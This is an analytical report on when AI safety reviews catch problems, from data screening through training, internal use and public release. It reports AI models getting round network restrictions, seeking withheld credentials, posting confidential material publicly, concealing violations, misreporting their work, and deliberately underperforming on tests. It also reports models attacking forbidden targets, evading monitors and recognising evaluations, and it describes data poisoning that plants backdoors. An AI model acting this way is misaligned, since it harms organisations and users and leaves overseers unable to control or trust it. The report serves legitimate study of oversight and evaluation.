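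The result came from a stress test on a small research model, in which researchers deliberately tried to get data past the screen and needed repeated attempts to do so. It shows that unsafe data can pass a screen, but not how often this happens with ordinary data, and accidents of this kind may well be rare. A screen gives the least assurance when somebody, or an AI model that writes training data, has had many chances to get past it.

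Reviewing each batch of data separately can miss risks that arise only when batches are combined. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean data. Reviewers therefore have to consider the whole mixture. They could also train a small model on it and test that model's behavior to observe some of the mixture's effects before the full training run, though a small model may not learn what a large one would.

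In RL, a model trains on environments, which are tasks paired with rules for rewarding the model. If a task rewards cheating, the model can learn to cheat. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem after their models took unauthorised actions in the summer of 2026. Reviewers could have looked for flaws in those environments before training, without forecasting the model's abilities. But Anthropic has thousands of environments, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026), so staff would probably have to check most of them automatically.

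### Why companies held back training in 2026

OpenAI paused RL in August and put its largest planned run on hold after it saw early evidence about Astra's hacking ability and after some of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI also mentioned rapid progress in its internal research.

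Both warnings came from models that already existed, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the plan for the large RL run had raised concerns. But several of the weaknesses OpenAI then worked on were in its research systems, and a review of the plan could have found them without knowing how capable the next model would be. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered most dangerous, including frontier RL runs, but not every training run in which a model used tools. Staff also removed shared services that might have been vulnerable and strengthened the barriers between research jobs and the internet.

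While the large run was on hold, OpenAI did smaller training runs and tests to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. A review before RL has an advantage here over one before pre-training, because staff already have a pre-trained model and can try a little RL on it first. They may still miss a behaviour that appears only in a larger run.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. Nolan reports that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Again, evidence from an existing model affected the training of others. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" to replace ad hoc decisions.

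Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks to pre-training is the clearest case of a company stopping before a model existed. No incident prompted it. Amodei's essay gives general reasons: AI was surpassing people in one field after another, and everything was happening faster. These reasons draw on evidence from earlier models and the industry as a whole, not on a fault in the plan for the next run. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security by January. The delay therefore has a condition for ending, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether the company has met it.

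The six-week delay may have little effect on when dangerous abilities arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so its staff can keep improving their methods while the large run waits. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix a serious weakness in its security, even if dangerous abilities arrive no later than they otherwise would.

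### What a safety case for training would need

These pauses depended on executives deciding that something was wrong. Under OpenAI's September proposal, no frontier RL run could continue without safety documentation, so developers would have to justify continuing a run instead of needing a reason to pause it. OpenAI eventually wants this documentation to become a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes such a case harder to support than one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

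*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy, and it counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. In a safety case for a training run, a developer could argue that the model will not be capable of serious harm. Before training, that argument depends on a forecast, and the record of late 2026 suggests leaving a wide margin for error. The developer could instead argue that the model could not escape or cause damage even if it turned out far more capable than expected. Staff can test much of this argument before training by attacking the training systems with the best existing model.

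An early review can do most about capability surprises by testing containment. Containment can limit the effects of an unexpected capability even though the review can't identify that capability in advance. But the tests cover only the attacks staff tried, and a new model may find a way out that earlier models missed.

OpenAI called for documentation before *continuing* a run, which is useful because the evidence improves as training proceeds. Reviewers could approve a run up to a certain checkpoint and review it again at that point. Meta already writes down the abilities it expects from a model. A company could also stop the run automatically if a score is unexpectedly high, so nobody would have to argue for a pause under pressure.

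### Why not stop every doubtful run?

Early review is attractive because it happens before there is a model that could cause harm. There are no weights to steal, and no model to take unauthorised actions. Changing the data or postponing training also costs much less than abandoning a finished model, and staff have not yet built products around the model.

A reviewer who has only a plan will raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of 100 planned runs would produce a dangerous surprise. The review flags four of those five, along with 20% of the 95 harmless runs, which is 19. Only four of the 23 flagged runs, or about 17%, are dangerous. If every flag meant a six-week delay, the company would delay harmless runs by a total of 114 weeks to catch four dangerous ones. A less disruptive first response, such as tighter containment and more frequent tests of checkpoints,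 would make this error rate much easier to accept.

Safety work before and during a training run costs money even if it doesn't stop the run. OpenAI's new security requirements caused what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A developer that does this work alone may fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the company's November proposals, reports OpenAI's argument that common rules would reduce this problem because each company would know what its rivals had to do.

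The length of a pause also matters. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than pause for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). CyberScoop reports that Amodei would rather block training until safeguards are ready than limit research computing, because blocking training would reward companies for building safer technology. A developer that finished its safety work early could start training early. But somebody would have to define "ready" before the pause began, and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits still doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a company would need to cross it.

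## What can a review before a model is used inside the company catch?

Once a model can follow instructions and use tools, reviewers can test it before the company's staff start working with it, instead of relying on forecasts. They have good reason to test well ahead of release, because a model can cause harm while nobody outside the company knows it exists.

### How can an unreleased model do harm?

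METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal the weights and use the model themselves. Employees could misuse it in secret. Or the model could act on goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control. METR contrasts AI models with cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, so a crash test or a choking test before sale comes early enough. AI development is more like research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories have to take precautions long before they have a product.

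A review just before internal use comes late for theft, which is already possible during training. For misuse by employees, it can show which of the model's skills are dangerous enough to justify restricting access. It is best timed to catch harmful actions by the model itself, because many of the opportunities for these come when staff connect the model to company systems. METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to keep their pre-release tests.

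Three months later, Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI models, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which explains why internal use can be riskier than public use. Staff may have a version with weaker safeguards than the public gets, and may let it change code or run commands on the company's infrastructure. They may also use it to build its successor, which then helps build the next model. Apollo worries that people could lose control of this process, especially if one of the models is scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to function normally). It recommends testing for scheming before internal use begins, and setting rules about which staff can use a model and for what.

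Apollo also worries that a few people inside a company could use secret AI abilities to gain enormous power, or even stage a coup. A review before internal use would be weak protection if the same people ran it. Sharing information about internal systems with government agencies, which Apollo also proposes, would protect better against this danger.

In 2025 the arguments for reviewing models before internal use were largely about future systems. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other work, sometimes with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines six ways the model could do serious harm from inside the company. It could do deliberately poor safety research, undermine a particular safety project, hide flaws in code or corrupt the training data of later models. It could also escape with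 its own weights, or keep running inside the company without permission. None of these requires a public release. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of these things. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for its earlier models.

Staff also use models for ambitious work before their public release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during "prerelease testing". A mistake in that kind of testing can damage real systems.

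### Three reviews of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview provides the best-documented comparison of safety reviews at different stages. Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour during training, required a 24-hour review before internal use, and monitored the model as staff used it.

For the training review, automated tools summarised several hundred thousand transcripts of RL episodes and rated how surprising or worrying each one was. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. Most notably, they found that the model occasionally got round network restrictions and downloaded material that gave it a shortcut to the answer. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. More broadly, the tools flagged the model in about 0.2% of episodes for widening its own access after something had blocked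 it. In every case of unauthorised internet access that the researchers saw, the model used it only to complete its task.

Anthropic checked its RL environments for flaws before training and fixed many of them. The *Alignment Risk Update* reports that the company still trained the model on some faulty environments. The resulting behaviour raised some concern, but staff did not know whether a model that cheated on training tasks would behave similarly in real work.

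With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time it kept the first usable version of the model out of its agentic tools, which let a model work through a task on its own with access to files and commands. For 24 hours, only a small group could test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen assessments in parallel.

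An automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, and the team repeated the audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Other assessments examined whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities and how well it could reason without writing anything down. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. The team also replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents and looked again at recent behaviour in RL, so this review relied partly on the same evidence as the training review.

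The team found no sign that the model consistently pursued goals its developers did not want. The model refused to take part in the thefts even under pressure. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block.

The review also produced some warnings, each of which gave the people monitoring internal use something specific to look for. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a covert side task without a monitor flagging it. It could do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes hidden planning more plausible. It also misrepresented its work by reporting steps it had not carried out and submitting proofs it had identified as wrong.

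Internal use then revealed the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. It also searched for credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and in several cases obtained them. In rare cases, it tried to conceal that it had broken a rule.

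Anthropic believes that the model had no hidden goal and was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means. If so, the review's main finding was correct, but the team had looked hardest for bad goals, and the trouble came from the model's recklessness in pursuing users' goals.

Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, but the company did not see it repeat the severe misbehaviour or the attempts at deception.

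### Why did the gate miss it?

Anthropic gives several reasons. The worst behaviour occurred in very long working sessions on networked computers, which the automated auditor struggles to simulate. It was also rare, so reviewers would have needed a great many transcripts to see it. Limiting the test to a small group kept the model contained but reduced the variety of tasks it faced. The 24-hour window encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier checkpoint to find any technical problems.

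A short calculation shows how much the rarity matters. Suppose a behaviour appears in each sample with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To make this chance 95%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. The table gives this *n* for rates from Anthropic's monitoring of internal use. Each rate is an upper limit, so each number of samples is a minimum.

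| Behaviour in internal use | Rate | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a restriction | Below 1 in 10,000 completions | 30,000 |
| Putting confidential information on pages that outsiders could open | Below 1 in 500,000 completions | 1.5 million |
| Clearly covering up a violation | Below 1 in 1 million transcripts | 3 million |

Anthropic's full alignment assessment of Mythos Preview was far more extensive than the 24-hour gate and generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. If the tests had been no more likely to provoke cover-ups than ordinary work is, those transcripts would probably have contained none.

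Testers can do better than this by making the temptation stronger. If a test raised the rate of cover-ups from one in a million to one in a thousand, 3,000 transcripts would be enough. In one of Anthropic's behavioural tests, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did so, and then published details of its success on public websites without being asked. (It did not gain access to its own weights or to Anthropic's internal systems.) A single well-chosen test can expose serious behaviour quickly, but testers have to guess which temptation to create, and the model may recognise an obviously artificial one as a test.

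Replaying real requests makes tests less artificial. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does this by giving past conversations to a candidate model. OpenAI reports that the method improved its estimates of how often models misbehave and helped it find new forms of misalignment before release. It has extended the method to tasks in which the model uses tools, and says the method can also inform risk assessments before internal deployment.

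However, replaying old requests leaves out the harder tasks people will give a more capable model, because they wrote those requests for an earlier one. As Anthropic's staff came to trust Mythos Preview, they gave it broader access and checked on it less often than they had with earlier models. Anthropic compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs.

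The training review had come closer to identifying the problem than the gate's conclusion suggests. The *Alignment Risk Update* notes a thematic link between the model's behaviour in training, such as widening its access when blocked, and what it later did in deployment. Some evidence of the risk therefore existed before staff had the model, although the review continued throughout training and part of it may have come after 24 February. Reviewers could build long, realistic work tasks around the worst training episodes to test directly whether the behaviour carries over into real work.

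Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile. It promised to repeat it for future models, rehearse the tests beforehand and run more of them inside the tools staff actually use. It has since reported a similar problem in a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, after monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of the model working around safety measures. These cases alone do not show that a review failed, because reviewers can know about a rare behaviour and still reasonably approve internal use.

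### Would a fixed waiting period help?

If one day was too short, an obvious remedy is to make companies wait longer. Anthropic adopted a waiting period as an experiment in November 2026. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's pledge: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI systems. Staff could still use the model for other software work from the first day, so the pledge would not have prevented every incident like those with Mythos Preview.

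The pledge is mainly meant to slow AI development. Amodei wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in an accelerating loop. Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate for this. Even on what he considers the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow once such a process took off, the waits would total only 84 days.

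Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for the industry, delayed it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The exact figures depend on a model of events that nobody has yet observed, but this explanation for the limited effect is convincing.

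A delay could be long enough to find faults without slowing AI progress much. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would require developers to spend a set number of days testing each saved checkpoint for safety before staff may use it for anything else. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those involving memory, long tasks or many copies working together, take longer to surface. When saving a checkpoint, the developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so an auditor who can check the model in use can tell whether it is the checkpoint that went through the waiting period.

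annawang would let developers keep training during the wait, partly because a pause in training would give them a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

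Ten days would have given the Mythos Preview team time to fix faulty tests and collect many more transcripts. But the wait could also have slowed the repairs. Anthropic improved the model by replacing early versions with better-behaved ones, and under this proposal each replacement would also have to wait before staff could use it. Meanwhile, staff would keep using a version with known faults or lose access to the model. The emergency exception is meant for specific incidents, so it might not cover an ordinary improvement in behaviour.

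A more basic objection is that a company could file a hash, wait ten days and then give the model to staff without testing it. To work as a gate, the rule also has to specify which tests the company must run and which results would keep the model out of use. Anthropic's pledge, as Häggström quotes it, specifies neither. More time also would not have solved every problem Anthropic identified, since a small group testing for two weeks may still see only a narrow range of tasks.

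One advantage of a fixed period over a list of tests is that nobody gets access to the model sooner by hurrying the testers. This only matters if the period is long enough for serious work. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes guidance from the EU's code of practice that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks, twice as long as Anthropic's wait. A review before internal use could be narrower than the full assessment the guidance covers, but 24 hours allows little more than what Anthropic calls a "coarse go/no-go check".

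Companies could also introduce a new model in steps. Staff might first use it for low-stakes work, with few permissions and close monitoring, and give it more access as they learned how it behaved. Apollo's proposal for tiered access would suit this approach. More employees could then try the model on varied tasks before using it for anything important, which would ease the conflict Anthropic described between containing a model and testing it realistically. The company would still need to decide in advance what behaviour would make it withdraw the model, because staff will be reluctant to give up a tool they rely on.

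### The gap between internal and public models

When a company's staff use a model that is withheld from the public, insiders have a tool that outsiders lack. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after staff began using Mythos Preview, warns that this gap can be dangerous in itself.

One argument for review before internal use concerns a company that uses an AI model to develop a more capable successor. If the first model has harmful goals, or is secretly loyal to a few people, it can pass those goals or that loyalty on. The successor may then be capable enough to appear safe in tests or to outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. Competition would also push the company to release it. A review before the successor's release would come too late, because the company would already have made the decisive mistake of letting the earlier model automate the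 research.

This is a strong reason to review a model before staff use it for AI research, and a reason not to delay only its public release. During such a delay, the company can continue the riskier internal work, and outsiders know less about what AI can do. Public access also lets independent researchers study the best models and spreads their benefits beyond one company. The post therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Its author would have released Mythos Preview soon after training and considers Anthropic's decision to hold it back an unnecessary delay.

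The post's author is far from confident that the benefits of public access outweigh the drawbacks. Delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term. A public model can also help competitors with their own AI research, and the author considers this perhaps the biggest drawback of release.

In a footnote, the author goes further and suggests that companies should release models that are nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research. The experience with Mythos Preview is a reason for caution. Anthropic discovered only through internal use that early versions behaved recklessly, and with an immediate release, customers would have encountered the same behaviour on their own systems. The author accepts that internal use can help a company assess a model, but would prefer to start in settings with lower stakes than AI research. A company could try a model on low-stakes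 internal work, then release it, and only then use it for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait would not guarantee this order, since it would probably have ended well before Mythos Preview went to outside partners, six weeks after internal use began.

A wait before internal use narrows the gap between staff access and public release only if the company delays the release by less than the wait. Suppose staff would normally get a model on day 1 and the public on day 60, a gap of 59 days. If staff have to wait until day 14 and the release stays on day 60, the gap shrinks to 46 days. If the company also postpones the release by 13 days, the gap is still 59 days.

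Companies can also tell outsiders about a model without releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes what they could disclose about an internal model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and who makes decisions about it. They could report some of this privately to regulators if publishing it would be risky. Amodei has also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and the company has begun working with them. Such evaluators could have followed the incidents with Mythos Preview during the six weeks before Anthropic announced the model. Disclosure would not let outside researchers or defenders use the model, and even a limited release to selected partners would lose most of the benefits of a public one, according to a guess in *Beware delaying public deployment*.

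## What does testing before public release catch and miss?

Testing before public release lets reviewers examine a nearly finished model before the public can misuse it. This makes it better suited than any earlier review to dangers that depend on wide access. Reviewers can find skills that nobody forecast, test the safeguards that customers will face, and still recommend a delay, a limited release or no release. OpenAI and Anthropic made four release decisions between April 2025 and September 2026, with very different results.

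### How evidence reaches the people who decide

Automated tests usually come first because staff can easily run them on many versions of a model. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview and on a version without safeguards. It reported the highest score across these versions to estimate the most the model could do.

Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a model's safeguards or get dangerous help from it, takes longer. Anthropic had experts compare Mythos Preview's help with biological weapons to that of human specialists. It also ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's work on a task. In one trial, biology PhD graduates tried to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical flaws. These tests took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint, then compared automated scores to confirm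 that the final model had similar abilities. So developers may run their most thorough tests on an earlier version of the model than the one they release.

Outside testers can notice things the company missed. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic also gave it to government organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government tester that works with several companies. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models internet access and disables some safety filters to measure what they could do, though in one such test AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

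At Anthropic, specialists then write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how it affects the company's assessment of risk. OpenAI's leaders decide after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. A bad result matters most if the company has agreed beforehand that it can stop a launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests that could block a ChatGPT launch at the time dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and factual errors, but mainly to track its progress.

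### Four release decisions

| Model and decision | Did reviewers find something unexpected? | Did the finding change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, released in April 2025 | Some testers sensed a problem but did not identify it | No. OpenAI withdrew the update after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, withheld from general release in April 2026 | Yes, a leap in hacking ability | Yes. Only selected partners got access |
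| GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 | Partly. OpenAI had defined the danger in advance | Yes. OpenAI delayed some work and added safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026 | Yes, more deception and overreach than in the previous version | Yes. OpenAI cancelled the release |

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered ChatGPT users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but the release process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' vague unease, and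 later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The user trial was poorly suited to catching this because it measured whether people liked the model, and a flattering model does well on that measure.

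By Sunday 27 April, after two days of real use, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block future launches, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

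Anthropic had much clearer evidence when it announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Its testers had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases build working attacks on them, with little human guidance. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Given the same flaws, Mythos Preview built working attacks very reliably in a test of 250 trials, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after the testers removed those two.

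The size of the jump in hacking ability was new information, and it led directly to the limited release. The organisations that got access maintain important software and could use the model only for cybersecurity. Company leaders chose to limit the release even though, according to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require it.

OpenAI acted on Astra before it was sure of the danger. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had the Critical level of hacking ability. It based this on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Acting then was sensible, because OpenAI needed until 1 September to confirm the rating.

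In those weeks, OpenAI collected much more evidence. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of building attacks from known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. Staff therefore assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

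OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and it added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. When people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would still have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses separate software to check for misuse, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considers risky. These protections sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

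Astra's Critical rating was surprising mainly because it came before OpenAI had revised its framework, though the company had defined that level in advance. The finding affected the timing and conditions of the release, and OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough to go ahead.

Two pre-release tests gave opposite impressions of how Astra would use its skills. OpenAI built one of them after the break-in at Hugging Face, using the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the break-in. It tested whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated hacking exercises. Astra invented fake identities to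 help it carry out supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people rely on. It ran these attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

Neither tester let the cyber safeguards block the model, so the safeguards cannot explain why the results differed. OpenAI's test closely followed one known incident, and a perfect score may mostly mean that the company had fixed that problem. AISI published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after customers began using Astra.

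That same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model could finish difficult tasks with less help than earlier models. He also reported that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to continuing without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation and told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

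OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet, so a decline in alignment in the next version was probably unexpected. The company could hardly have measured that decline without a trained model to test. Cancelling the release was expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the cancellation came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision is consistent with the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, since deception had now helped to block a launch.

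Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that governments should be able to make it. Any company can profit from having the best model on the market, and OpenAI's competitors may be less careful with a similar result. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it would have to check each one for the same faults.

### Weak elicitation

Reviewers can miss an ability because they never got the model to show it, and time and money limit every test. Outside testers ran Mythos Preview through simulated computer networks, and its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could use. In an outside test of AI research that allowed little time for experiments, the model rediscovered four of five key ideas from an unpublished project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports both sets of results as a lower bound on what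 the model can do. Mythos Preview also failed to complete an attack on simulated industrial equipment, and it is hard to know whether it lacked the skill or needed a bigger budget.

Some tests are too easy. Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems that Anthropic used from a public hacking benchmark, on every attempt, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a model that could only just solve them all. Anthropic acknowledges that its judgements now rely more on trends and on reports from its own staff, which are harder for outsiders to check.

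Improving prompts takes little effort and can draw out a model's abilities, but it doesn't always work. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless they received a password. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, the models that hid their ability most robustly revealed it only after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrow set of examples. This is a good reason to fine-tune models before important tests, but companies don't always do it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and in the most realistic setting the model succeeded about 4–5% of the time. Anthropic considers this close to the best that prompting could achieve, and did not try fine-tuning.

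Different testers can also get different results from the same model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had an average success rate of 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (those with strong defences), while OpenAI's experts got Astra to break into a hardened browser and operating system. The two groups may have defined "hardened" differently. Still, OpenAI's Critical level requires success against hardened targets, so a review that relied only on results like Irregular's might have rated Astra one level too low.

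A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic used another AI model to screen 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, and a researcher read the 20 that it flagged. In one, Mythos Preview had found the answers by cheating and submitted a less accurate result to avoid suspicion. In four others, it scored lower because it refused to cheat, which is good behaviour but still makes the model look less able.

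Screening of this kind may not catch a model that deliberately underperforms more skilfully. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected in tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI might therefore not notice if the model did this of its own accord, though the tests do not show that it does, because it was following instructions.

### Evaluation awareness

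A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

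A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, the tool found signs that the model was considering that it might be in a test. In one transcript, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium and reasoned aloud about the danger of nuclear proliferation, while the tool's descriptions mentioned a safety evaluation.

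Anthropic also counted individual replies, or turns. Of these, 7.6% showed awareness of a test and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company, the researchers found private suspicion in seven, or roughly 0.3%. The model therefore seems able to tell many of Anthropic's tests from ordinary work. Part of the difference may instead arise because the tests involve much tenser situations, which might also make the model suspicious in real life.

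The average rate of suspicion matters less than which tests the model recognises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations but never when it suspected a test. If it recognised a random 29% of the tests, reviewers would measure a rate of 7.1% and still see the problem. If it recognised 95% of the tests for that behaviour, they would measure only 0.5%. Mythos Preview suspected a test more often in certain scenarios, such as those where it was threatened with shutdown or had a lot of freedom when the stakes were high. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others, which is somewhat reassuring.

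Researchers can check the effect more directly by suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with an early version of the model by weakening the internal activity patterns associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 did in the standard tests. The standard tests probably made the model look a little safer than it was, but Anthropic found no sign that they concealed severe misbehaviour.

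A model can also look worse in testing because it suspects it is being tested. Jackson reports that GPT-6 Astra often appeared to know it was in a simulation during AISI's tests, and it may have attacked more freely because it believed nobody could get hurt. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning. The model was uncertain whether the situation was real and attacked anyway, including targets it had stated were real.

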